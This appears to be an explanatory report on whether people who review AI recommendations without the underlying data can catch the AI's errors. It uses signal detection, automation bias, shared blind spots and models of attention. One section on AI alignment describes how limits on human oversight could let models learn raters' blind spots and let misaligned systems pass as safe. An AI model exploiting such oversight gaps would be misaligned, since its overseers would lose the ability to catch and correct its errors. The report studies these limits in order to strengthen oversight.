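# Whether people who review AI recommendations without the underlying data can detect the AI's errors

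## What reviewing a recommendation involves, and how error detection is measured

In human review of AI recommendations, a person can accept, reject or query what an AI system proposes before anyone acts on it. For example, an insurance clerk might see only the line "deny claim, risk 0.82" above two buttons, one to approve the denial and one to reject it. The letters and invoices from which the system computed the score are in another program, or never reach the clerk. If the system misread an invoice, the clerk has to detect the error from the recommendation and the score alone.

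Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and many organisations have given someone a role like the clerk's without being legally required to. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for such oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. Whether the clerk protects anyone depends on how many wrong denials the clerk stops, which may depend on what information the clerk can see.

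The reviewer is the person in the clerk's position, called the "overseer" in much of the literature. The underlying data is the case material from which the system made its recommendation (here the file, elsewhere a scan, a source text or a set of sensor readings).

### Three conditions of access

In output-only review, the person sees the recommendation, perhaps with a score or an explanation, but none of the underlying data. The reviewer can still check the recommendation against what they already know. For example, a clerk who knows that the company always pays for ambulance rides will question a recommendation to deny one.

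Under a second condition, the data are available but take time to read. The clerk can open the file, but reading it takes six minutes and eighty claims are waiting. Looking up the data to test a recommendation before deciding on it is called a cross-check. The clerk must choose which files to cross-check before knowing what is in them. If the clerk's model of the problem is misspecified, meaning that it gives no weight to how the world really works, the clerk may not open the files that would correct that model.

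In the third condition, the reviewer has the data in full view, as when a radiologist has the scan on the screen next to the AI's finding, and could in principle do the whole job alone. In practice, the second and third conditions are not sharply separated, because a reviewer with three hundred pages on the screen may not have the hours needed to read them.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, control over one's own actions, fitting intentions, and epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation. The clerk can change the outcome by using the reject button. The clerk may lack epistemic access, but the definition requires only enough knowledge to do the job, so it does not automatically rule out output-only review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of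 the Loop* (2026) sets a stricter standard, on which a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop". Read literally, that standard disqualifies the clerk. The same paper describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one request after another stop attending to what they approve, so giving reviewers access to the data does not guarantee that they will use it.

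### One wrong recommendation, or a faulty system

A case-level error is one wrong recommendation, such as a recommendation to deny a claim the company should have paid. A model-level error is a fault that makes a system wrong in a patterned way across many cases. Suppose the claims system reads every invoice in Japanese yen as if it were in euros, and so recommends denying nearly everyone who fell ill in Japan. Each of those recommendations is also a case-level error, and a clerk might reject several in a month without suspecting a common cause. An analyst might find the fault in an afternoon from a table of recommended denials by country, without opening a claim file.

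Gaube and colleagues distinguish two kinds of oversight, which organisations often assign to different people. In real-time oversight, someone halts or overrides single outputs; their example is a radiologist who corrects one patient's report. In systemic oversight, someone watches the system's aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and has it retrained or redesigned; their example is a designer who monitors whether a model's performance drifts.

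People can detect an AI's individual errors without noticing that the system has become less reliable. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. Participants could replay the recordings freely, and the researchers had told them that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. Its accuracy in the experiment fell from 90% in the first ten cases to 60%, then 50%, then zero. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, participants still classified 58% of the sounds correctly, so they overrode the AI more often than not. Yet only 12.5% of them reported afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers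 asked directly about changes.

The 58% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. In the last block, the researchers had also deliberately mismatched sound and picture to give a further clue that something was broken. Even so, most of the participants who were rejecting wrong recommendations did not conclude, or at least did not report, that the system making them had failed.

### Signal detection applied to review

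Signal detection theory offers a well-developed way to measure how well reviewers detect errors in individual cases. Psychologists built it for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, where a listener can be right either by hearing well or by saying "yes" often. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed treating the reviewer as the listener and a wrong recommendation as the tone. They count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors, but for unfairness someone must first choose a standard of fairness, since without one there is no fact about whether the reviewer was right to object.

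In this theory, every recommendation gives the reviewer some impression that it is wrong. The impression is stronger on average for wrong recommendations than for correct ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects any recommendation for which the impression is stronger than some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold, and it reflects the reviewer's general tendency to accept or reject recommendations, regardless of the case. Langer and colleagues call the criterion response bias.

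Suppose the clerk reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Clerk flags | Clerk accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Correct recommendations | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The error detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the clerk flags, 30 out of 50, or 60%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct ones that the clerk flags, 95 out of 950, or 10%. To get from these rates to d′ and c one uses Φ⁻¹, the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve:

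d′ = Φ⁻¹(0.60) − Φ⁻¹(0.10) = 0.25 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.5

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(0.60) + Φ⁻¹(0.10)] = −½ [0.25 + (−1.28)] ≈ 0.5

A positive c means that the clerk leans towards accepting.

By comparison, a colleague who flags one recommendation in ten at random, without reading any, flags 10% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The two terms in d′ cancel, so sensitivity is zero. The same is true of any other share flagged at random. The limiting cases are accepting everything, where both rates are 0%, and rejecting everything, where both are 100%. Sensitivity is zero in these cases too, even though rejecting everything catches every error. An error detection rate on its own is therefore very weak evidence of how well a reviewer can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones.

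Overall accuracy is an even worse measure of error detection. The clerk decides 885 of the 1,000 cases correctly, while someone who approves every recommendation unread gets 950 right. Because errors are rare, that person scores higher than the clerk, even though the clerk stops 30 wrong denials.

The function Φ⁻¹ is infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, and tests with few planted errors often produce such rates. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends for tests of how well people check AI work, adds half a case to each count and one to each total. This correction can mislead when the groups differ much in size. For someone who accepts all 1,000 recommendations above, it gives a d′ of about 0.9 only because one group has 50 cases and the other has 950. In that situation the two raw rates, both zero, are the better guide.

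The rarity of errors also lowers the predictive value of a flag, which is the probability that a flagged recommendation is wrong. For the clerk, it is 30 out of 125, or 24%. About three in four flags are false alarms, even though the clerk discriminates moderately well, and the people who handle the flagged claims may soon tire of them.

Should the clerk flag less, then, or more? With the same sensitivity and a neutral criterion (c = 0), the clerk would catch about 39 of the 50 errors and reject about 210 correct recommendations. The best place for the line depends on how common errors are and on what each outcome costs. In the standard formula, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives, a reviewer should flag a case when the evidence is at least β\* times as likely to come from a wrong recommendation as from a correct one, where

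β\* = [P(correct) / P(wrong)] × [(V_accept + C_false) / (V_catch + C_miss)]

V_accept and V_catch are the values of rightly accepting a recommendation and of catching an error, and C_false and C_miss are the losses from a false rejection and from a missed error. In the clerk's case the first factor is 950/50, or 19, so if all the stakes are equal, the clerk should require evidence of 19 to 1 before flagging anything. The clerk's actual criterion is about 2.2 to 1, which is right if catching an error matters about nine times as much as sparing a correct recommendation. A reviewer who accepts most recommendations is therefore not necessarily lazy or credulous. On this account, over-reliance means using a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, so diagnosing it requires specifying the stakes.

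In experiments, criterion can differ between groups without a significant difference in sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme, either unaided or with one of several kinds of help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who received a recommendation were more inclined than the unaided group to say a theme was present, but neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. The criterion here is for saying that a theme is present, not for rejecting the AI's advice, so the parallel with the clerk is loose.

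*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel, with language models as the reviewers. Five models accepted or rejected recommendations, some of which contained planted errors. The study varied how elaborate an account of its checking came with each recommendation, and whether each piece of evidence was labeled with the option it described. The evidence was always shown, and the models together caught at least 99% of the errors whatever account they were given. But one model wrongly rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when given no account and 96% when given the most elaborate one. A test that counted only caught errors would have given that model a nearly perfect score in both cases.

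### Automation bias

The idea that an automated aid can itself cause errors comes from aviation. In the 1990s, airlines were automating cockpits to reduce human error, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, of the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied the effects. They coined the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself.

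Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following an incorrect automated recommendation, as when a clerk approves a mistaken denial. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a clerk approves a forged invoice that triggered no warning.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those who had only the gauges. Those with the aid also followed an average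 of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges were on the same screen.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They also underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so an inflated opinion of its accuracy does not explain why they followed it, at least on average.

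In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, so it is not limited to students using a simulator. They considered attention central to explaining the bias and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's second experiment slightly qualifies the conclusion about training, because teaching students about the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

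The clerk's table of 1,000 recommendations does not include omission errors, because it counts only what the system put forward. Someone has to look at the underlying data to find the cases the system missed, since a reviewer who sees only its alerts cannot find them.

### Why the question matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems behave as people want them to. In 2026 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and their co-authors argued that it is largely a problem about people. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that human judgments enter at every stage: people curate the training data, state the preferences from which models learn, audit the finished systems and oversee them at work. They name five bottlenecks in this supervision:

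- biased and context-sensitive judgment
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning, that is, reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- expertise-limited verification, where the supervisor does not know enough to check the answer

The third and fifth apply directly to someone reviewing recommendations. Lacking the underlying data is a separate problem, because even an expert with unlimited time cannot verify a summary of a document she cannot open.

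In training, a reviewer's mistakes affect more than the case being reviewed, because developers commonly adjust a model towards the answers that raters prefer. AISI's research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, gives the example of raters who judge code that a model has written and cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. If their mistakes are random, many will cancel out over thousands of ratings. But if the raters share a blind spot, training rewards answers containing the errors they miss, and the model learns to make those errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) extends the concern to a future in which AI systems carry out alignment research themselves. It argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on research tasks that are hard to supervise, and that undetected systematic errors could lead a developer to release a misaligned system in the belief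 that it is safe.

One proposed remedy is to give the human judges an AI assistant. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on questions that included spotting deception and unsafe plans. On the questions that a model got wrong, panels of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% of the time when they saw three candidate answers from an AI. Accuracy on these questions was also lower when an AI split the question into parts and filled in most of them, at 21.8% compared with 36.2% without this help. These comparisons between conditions do not establish that the help caused the drop. Over all questions, accuracy was 64.5% with the second kind of help and 62.5% without it, so a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would have recorded an improvement.

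## What a recommendation alone can reveal: the statistical limits

Even a reviewer who reasons perfectly can miss errors, because the recommendation may not contain the information needed to catch them. How many errors they can catch depends on what they know besides the recommendation.

### With only the track record

Suppose the clerk knows nothing about insurance and sees only the system's recommendations, 5% of which have been wrong in past audits. As far as the clerk can tell, each new recommendation has the same 5% chance of being wrong, so the best choice for one is the best choice for all. The clerk should accept them all if a missed error and a false rejection are equally harmful, and reject them all only if a missed error is more than 19 times as harmful as a false rejection.

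Accepting some recommendations and rejecting others at random does not help. A clerk who rejects one in twenty at random, to match the error rate, decides 90.5% of cases correctly, compared with 95% for a clerk who accepts them all. The best policy is therefore to accept every recommendation or reject every one, an all-or-nothing pattern that psychologists have looked for in experiments with alarms. The clerk can sensibly decide whether to use the system, but this policy has zero sensitivity, meaning that it does not distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones.

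A score changes this only a little. If recommendations with a score near 0.5 are wrong 30% of the time and those near 0.8 are wrong 5% of the time, the clerk can treat the two groups differently, but must still treat every recommendation within a group the same way. A system that reads yen as euros may attach a high score to every mistaken denial, and the clerk will then accept those denials along with the correct ones.

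The track record may itself be hard to learn. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* models someone who supervises a machine on repeated high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy. The supervisor finds out whether the machine was right only after deciding to act. In some situations the supervisor never works out whether the machine is the better judge, and keeps overruling it now and then without dismissing it. In others the supervisor may wrongly conclude that the machine is better. A clerk has a similar difficulty if nobody audits denials, because a mistaken denial that the customer does not appeal looks like a correct one.

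### When the reviewer also knows something

Most reviewers have some knowledge of their own. Suppose that every claim should be either paid or denied, that the AI is right on 90% of claims, and that the clerk, going by general experience, would be right on 70%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the clerk is just as likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Out of 100 claims, both are right on 63, only the AI is right on 27, only the clerk is right on 7, and both are wrong on 3.

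The clerk and the AI disagree about 34 claims, and the AI is right about 27 of them (79%). A rational clerk who must decide at once, and who considers missed errors and false rejections equally bad, therefore never overrides the AI. Overriding becomes the better choice only when a missed error is about four times as bad as a false rejection.

The clerk's opinion is still useful for deciding which files to open. When the clerk and the AI disagree, the chance that the AI is wrong rises from 10% to 21%, and when they agree it falls below 5%. A clerk who opens the file at every disagreement opens 34 files and finds 7 of the 10 errors. Opening 34 files at random would find three or four. If opening the file always reveals the right answer, the clerk and the AI together are right about 97% of claims. In output-only review the clerk has no file to open, so the best policy is to accept every recommendation,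 and the clerk's opinion doesn't improve accuracy.

Could a second clerk settle the disagreements instead? *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares that arrangement with the usual one, in which a single person sees the AI's advice and decides whether to take it. If the second clerk is also right 70% of the time, independently of the first, the team is right about 87% of claims, which is worse than accepting every recommendation. For the usual arrangement the paper gives this formula:

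accuracy = p_H p_AI + p_H (1 − p_AI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) p_AI HR

Here p_H and p_AI are the accuracies of the person and the AI. HR is the share of correct advice that the person takes after first judging the case wrongly, and FAR is the share of wrong advice that the person takes after first judging it rightly. For the clerk, the formula gives 0.63 + 0.07(1 − FAR) + 0.27 HR. Taking all advice gives an accuracy of 0.90. To do better, a clerk who rejects half of the wrong advice when the AI disagrees with their first judgment must reject less than 13% of the correct advice in such cases. This requires a sensitivity of about 1.1 on those cases.

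Overriding makes more sense for a clerk whose knowledge is uneven. Suppose the clerk is certain of the answer in a fifth of cases, such as the ambulance rides that the company always pays for, and is right in 62.5% of the rest. The clerk's overall accuracy is still 70%. By overriding only when certain, the clerk catches a fifth of the AI's errors and rejects no correct recommendations, which raises the pair's accuracy from 90% to 92%.

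In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider a person and an algorithm who each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Both are calibrated, meaning that when either gives 80%, the answer is yes in 80% of cases. The paper proves that the only fixed rules for combining the two probabilities into one answer that are guaranteed never to do worse than the less accurate party are those that always follow the same party, except where the other is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities can do worse than both parties, as can following whichever is more confident.

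The reason is that calibration holds over all of a person's cases and can break down in a subset. A clerk who is 95% sure is right 95% of the time overall, but may be right much less often in the cases where the AI disagrees. Calibration guarantees the clerk's accuracy in those cases only when the clerk is certain. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that combining judgments usually fails. Peng and colleagues point out that people can combine judgments successfully if the judgments are independent, or if there are data on how the two parties' errors are correlated. The 79% in the clerk's example came from assuming independence.

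### Shared blind spots

Independence is a strong assumption, since an illegible invoice may lead both the clerk and the AI to make mistakes. Suppose the two are as accurate as before, but the clerk is right in only 30% of the cases the AI gets wrong.

| | Independent errors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63% | 67% |
| Only the AI right | 27% | 23% |
| Only the clerk right | 7% | 3% |
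| Both wrong | 3% | 7% |
| Clerk and AI disagree | 34% | 26% |
| AI right when they disagree | 79% | 88% |
| AI wrong when they agree | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| Share of AI errors that disagreement flags | 70% | 30% |

Disagreement now flags 26% of the cases and 30% of the errors, so it is barely better than picking files at random. Its sensitivity as a signal falls from about 1.05 to 0.13. Agreement now offers almost no reassurance either, because the AI is wrong in 9.5% of the cases where the clerk agrees with it, compared with 10% of all cases.

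Someone who knows only the two accuracy figures, 90% and 70%, cannot tell which column applies. Finding out requires a record of both parties' answers to the same cases, made before either has seen the other's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes such audits for doctors and language models, and its authors know of no reporting standard for clinical AI that requires them. They cite mammography as an example of a partly shared blind spot, since lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose tend to be hard for AI too.

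Where people and models share only some blind spots, they could in principle correct each other. Shi and colleagues found considerable room for this on their safety questions, but on average, the methods they tried for combining the two sets of judgments improved little on the better set alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer may also misjudge how much evidence their agreement with the AI provides. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two independent flags raise it to 83.1%. If both flags come from the same shadow on an X-ray and always appear together, the second adds no information and the probability remains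 6.5%. Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. The reviewer's model is then misspecified, because it gives no weight to the possibility that the sources overlap.

Amin and colleagues work out what this mistake costs. In their model, the person and the AI each average a set of clues about an unknown quantity, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how precise each source is but combines the two as if λ were zero. The expected squared error of the person's final estimate is

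1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The three τ's are the precisions (one divided by the variance) of what everyone knew beforehand, the person's clues and the AI's clues. The first term is the error that would remain if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap.

When λ is below one half, advice improves the person's estimates however imprecise the AI is. When λ is above one half, advice improves them only if the AI's precision exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H), and a less precise AI makes them worse. If the overlap is greater still, the person with advice never outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. A rational person who allowed for the overlap would never do worse with the advice than without it.

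According to the formula, giving reviewers access to the AI's data can increase their expected error. When all three precisions are 1 and there is no overlap, the expected error is 0.33. If the person also reads half of the AI's clues, the error rises to 0.37, because the person now counts those clues twice. This is a weak reason to hide the file, because the model assumes that the AI never misreads a clue. It therefore leaves out the main benefit of opening the file, which for a clerk is finding out whether the system has misread an invoice.

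### Faults that show up in the totals

Reviewers who cannot identify any single wrong recommendation may still be able to prove that many are wrong. For example, if 5% of claims are fraudulent and the system flags 20%, three quarters of its flags are wrong even if it has flagged every fraudulent claim. An analyst can work this out from the two rates without opening a file. Similarly, a system that flags only 1% of claims must be missing at least four fifths of the fraudulent ones.

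The calculation needs a figure for the true rate of fraud from some other source, and it can expose a problem but never rule one out. If 5% of claims are fraudulent, a system that flags 5% may still have flagged all the wrong ones. The calculation is more powerful when applied to groups of claims. If the system that misreads yen recommends denying 90% of the claims from Japan, and the company has never had good reason to deny more than 5% of claims from any country, the recommendation is wrong for at least 85% of the Japanese claims.

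Hospitals can make the same calculation for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software company Epic sells a widely used model that predicts sepsis, and in 2021 University of Michigan researchers found that it raised alerts on nearly a fifth of all hospitalized patients (MedCity News, 2021). Many hospitals have since replaced it with a second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 227,091 hospital visits. They set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At Michigan, 4.1% of the visits in the analysis involved sepsis, and the published rates imply that the model flagged about 19% of visits. A hospital could calculate from those two percentages alone that at most about 22% of the flags were right. The measured figure was 13%, lower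 because the model missed 40% of the sepsis cases.

A nurse can use the low ceiling to judge how much to trust a single alert, but it does not prove a malfunction. Hospitals may accept many false alarms to miss fewer cases, and the second version was better than the first at every site.

When nobody knows the true rate, comparing two systems can sometimes reveal errors. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, start from the identity that the number of flags a system raises equals its correct flags plus its false ones. Suppose two systems read the same 100 claims, one flags 80 as fraudulent and the other flags 10, and the company requires each to be right about more than half of the fraudulent claims and more than half of the honest ones. The system with 10 flags can meet this standard only if fewer than 20 claims are fraudulent,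 and the system with 80 flags only if more than 60 are. At least one system must therefore be failing, however many claims are fraudulent.

A smaller difference in the number of flags may not be enough to prove that either system fails the standard. Systems that flag 60 and 20 claims could both meet it if 30 claims were fraudulent. But if the company knows that 60 are fraudulent, the system with 20 flags has found at most a third of them and fails. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also stress that such an alarm doesn't go off when all the systems fail in the same way, and that the absence of an alarm never proves that they are working.

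*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) tested the method on 25 comparisons of chatbot answers. The language model GPT-4 and a group of researchers had both judged each comparison as a win for one side or a tie. The totals alone were enough to prove that at least one of the two judges was right less than about 46% of the time on some type of answer. This proof was sound but greatly understated the problem, since GPT-4 was right on only about 14% of the ties when checked against other human experts.

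### When a cross-check is worth its cost

Cross-checks take time, so even a rational reviewer with access to the data will leave some recommendations unchecked. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a rule for a reviewer who can judge at a glance how risky an AI's draft is. The reviewer should check a draft if the probability π that it contains an error is above

π\* = θ / (κK)

θ is the cost of a unit of the reviewer's time, K is the loss from an error that gets through, and κ is the rate at which checking reduces the remaining risk. The first unit of checking is worth κKπ and costs θ, so checking pays when the first quantity is larger. The reviewer should then continue until the remaining risk has fallen to π\*, which takes longer for riskier drafts. If every draft looks equally risky, the reviewer should check all of them or none, as with accepting and rejecting.

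θ depends on how long the queue is, because every minute spent on one draft delays all the drafts behind it. In a numerical example, Bartolucci and Vivo make risky drafts more common and leave everything else unchanged. Reviewers spend longer on checking, the queue grows, θ rises, and the threshold goes up from 10.6% to 32.9%. At the first threshold, the clerk with independent errors would open the file after a disagreement, when the risk is 21%. At the second, the clerk would open no files at all. Reviewers in this model check less carefully just when the work becomes more dangerous, and they do so without any bias or fatigue.

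In Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and an error that gets through takes 600 minutes to fix, so checking saves time on average only if more than 4.5% (27/600) of briefs contain an error. The AI reviewer Lijo tested mostly checked either everything or nothing, and switched between the two near that threshold. When it was told that 3% of the drafts were wrong, although 30% were, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate.

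The paper also has a more general model, in which the time needed to find an error varies, as in a search. In this model, a rational reviewer misses errors in the same share of all drafts however good the AI is, until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worth the time. In Lijo's example, that share is 0.85%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer catches about 91% of its errors. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer catches about 57% of them, and if it is wrong less than 0.85% of the time, the reviewer stops checking and catches none. A low detection rate may therefore mean that the reviewer is rationally saving time on a reliable system.

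Reviewing recommendations without the underlying data depends on the reviewer knowing how reliable the system is. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 4.5% of its briefs contain an error, someone must check about 67 of them and find no errors. Those checks require that data, so reviewers who see only the output cannot gather the evidence needed to justify reviewing this way.

### Searching less after good advice

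Advice can also lead reviewers to search for less information themselves. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) ask when this makes decisions worse. In their model, a rational person receives advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. The person cares about the result minus the cost of the search, but the researchers judge only the result, as a patient would.

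If the truth can take only two forms, such as ill or healthy, advice never lowers the average quality of the decision. With three it can. In the paper's example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient:

| Patient's condition | Probability | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 30% | +1 |
| Treatment would be harmful | 60% | −3 |
| Severe | 10% | +3 |

Not treating is worth zero in every case. Without advice, the doctor orders tests, and the decisions are worth 0.364 on average. If an AI identifies every severe case without error, the doctor treats those patients, which contributes 0.3 to the average. For the others, the possible benefit of treatment is too small to justify the cost of testing, so the doctor neither tests nor treats them. Patients with the mild condition lose a treatment that would have helped some of them, and the average value of the decisions falls by 17.6%,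 to 0.300. The doctor is still better off because there are no tests to pay for.

Nothing the AI reported was wrong. The loss resembles an omission error because the doctor stops looking when the system raises no flag, but here stopping is rational. The doctor also knows exactly what each test could reveal, unlike a person with channeled attention, who attends only to information that seems useful under a possibly mistaken model. The loss can occur even with only two options, which is all the doctor had. It depends instead on how many conditions the patient might have, and an insurance claim can be wrong in many more than three ways.

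In another example, advice diverts attention instead of ending the search. A person sorts cases into three important categories and one routine one, and the advice often raises the probability that a case is routine. The person then spends less effort telling the important categories apart. The loss is only about 0.6%.

More informative advice can make decisions worse. Chen, Lin and Huang prove that wherever some advice lowers the quality of decisions, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers quality and then raises it. Quality falls while the advice is good enough to discourage the person from searching but not good enough to replace what the search would have found.

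## Why attention goes to the wrong place when the reviewer's own model is mistaken

Reviewers often don't know what a check could reveal, unlike the doctor who stopped ordering tests after good advice. Suppose the clerk believes the claims system makes mistakes only when an invoice is hard to read. The clerk opens the file when the scan is blurred and approves the other recommendations without opening their files. Claims from Japan arrive with clear printed invoices, so the clerk never opens them and never learns that the system reads yen as euros.

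In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) ask when someone with a mistaken model will eventually notice the mistake. Their theory concerns people in general, and its examples include patients, shopkeepers and investors. It builds on Schwartzstein's 2014 theory of selective attention, in which someone who wrongly thinks a factor is unimportant ignores it and so never sees the evidence that it matters.

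The paper has not yet been published in a journal. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues first issued it in 2018 through Harvard Business School. Rabin's list of *Working Papers* still has the August 2023 version, and according to Gagnon-Bartsch's *Publications*, a journal has asked for revisions.

### How a mistake survives

In the theory, a person repeatedly faces the same kind of decision. Each time, she chooses an action x, observes an outcome y and receives a payoff u(x, y). Her model, m, assigns a probability to each way the world might work. It is misspecified if it gives zero probability to the way the world really works, m\*. This is the only mistake the theory allows. She otherwise updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and does what seems best.

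By time t she has been exposed to a full history of events, h_t. What she notices is a coarser version, n_t, which lumps together histories that she sees no reason to tell apart. Her way of attending is a sufficient attentional strategy if, according to her own model, the details she ignores could never improve her decisions:

max_x E_m[u(x, y) | n_t] = max_x E_m[u(x, y) | h_t]

The left side is the best payoff she can expect given what she noticed, and the right side is the best she could expect if she had noticed everything. Because both expectations come from her model m, a strategy can pass this test while ignoring information that would be very valuable to her. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues mostly study minimal strategies, in which she ignores everything her model allows her to ignore. At the extreme, she notices only which action currently looks best.

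Whether she discovers the mistake depends on how well her model explains what she noticed, compared with the truth:

L_t = P(n_t | m) / P(n_t | m\*)

If there is any chance that this ratio comes arbitrarily close to zero over time, the error is attentionally unstable. If it does, what she notices becomes overwhelmingly more likely under the true model than under hers, and the theory assumes that she abandons hers. If the ratio stays above some fixed positive value under some sufficient strategy, the error is attentionally stable, and she can hold it forever. The theory covers only errors she would discover if she noticed everything, so a lack of data cannot explain why she keeps them.

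The paper's main example is a patient who can take a medicine each time she has a cold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quick recovery is worth $10 to her and a dose costs $2. Half of all colds clear up quickly whether or not she takes the medicine, so it does nothing. She is certain that only 20% clear up quickly without it, but has an open mind about how well it works. An acquaintance always makes the opposite choice, so she could observe both treated and untreated colds.

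She thinks she already knows how often untreated colds clear up quickly, so she tracks only treated ones. She correctly learns that 50% of those clear up quickly. She concludes that the medicine raises her chance of a quick recovery by 30 percentage points, which is worth $3 to her, so she keeps paying $2 a dose for medicine that doesn't help.

If she had noticed 100 untreated colds, of which 50 cleared up quickly, the ratio for them would be (0.2/0.5)⁵⁰ × (0.8/0.5)⁵⁰, or about one in five billion. Almost anyone would give up a belief on such evidence. But the treated colds are consistent with her model. If she began by thinking there was a one-in-five chance that 50% of treated colds clear up quickly, the ratio for the colds she notices settles near 0.2.

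A less certain patient is more likely to discover her mistake. Suppose she thinks the rate without medicine is either 20% or 35%. The medicine is worth buying at 20% but not at 35%, where it would add only $1.50 of benefit for $2, so she has a reason to count untreated colds. Her tally approaches 50%, which neither rate can explain. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues call this incidental learning, because she finds the mistake while looking for something else. She could still miss it if she remembered only which rate seemed more likely and not the tally itself.

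### Which mistakes last

A mistaken belief therefore lasts longer when the person is certain of it. The paper also sorts errors by whether they can persist regardless of the person's goals, in a setting that does not change over time. Overlooking a possible outcome or a factor that predicts outcomes can persist in this way. Expecting something that never happens is easier to expose. So is believing that an irrelevant factor matters, if the person is unsure how large its effect is and has a reason to measure it.

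A clerk's false suspicion is therefore easier to correct than a missing one. A clerk who wrongly suspects that the system mishandles dental claims will open the dental files and find them in order, but one who has never thought about currencies has no reason to open the files that would bring them to mind.

True information can also entrench an error. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues show that telling someone a fact she would have worked out from the data may remove her only reason to look at the data. Telling her something true that contradicts what she would have concluded can instead expose the error.

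The theory applies mainly to model-level errors. No single denial is surprising enough to overturn the clerk's model. The evidence is the share of Japanese claims that the system recommends denying, and the clerk's model gives them no reason to calculate it.

### Following an algorithm

The paper's Proposition 6 is the result most relevant to AI review. The first of its two parts concerns a person who gets an extra option, d, that carries out whatever strategy is best according to her own model, such as a button that applies an algorithm's recommendation. There is then always a sufficient attentional strategy under which she never discovers her error.

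Under her own model, no strategy beats always choosing d, so she only needs to notice that she is choosing it. That observation is certain under both her model and the true one, so the ratio L_t stays at 1 forever. Without that option, she might have needed to study the data to decide what to do, and might have found something her model could not explain.

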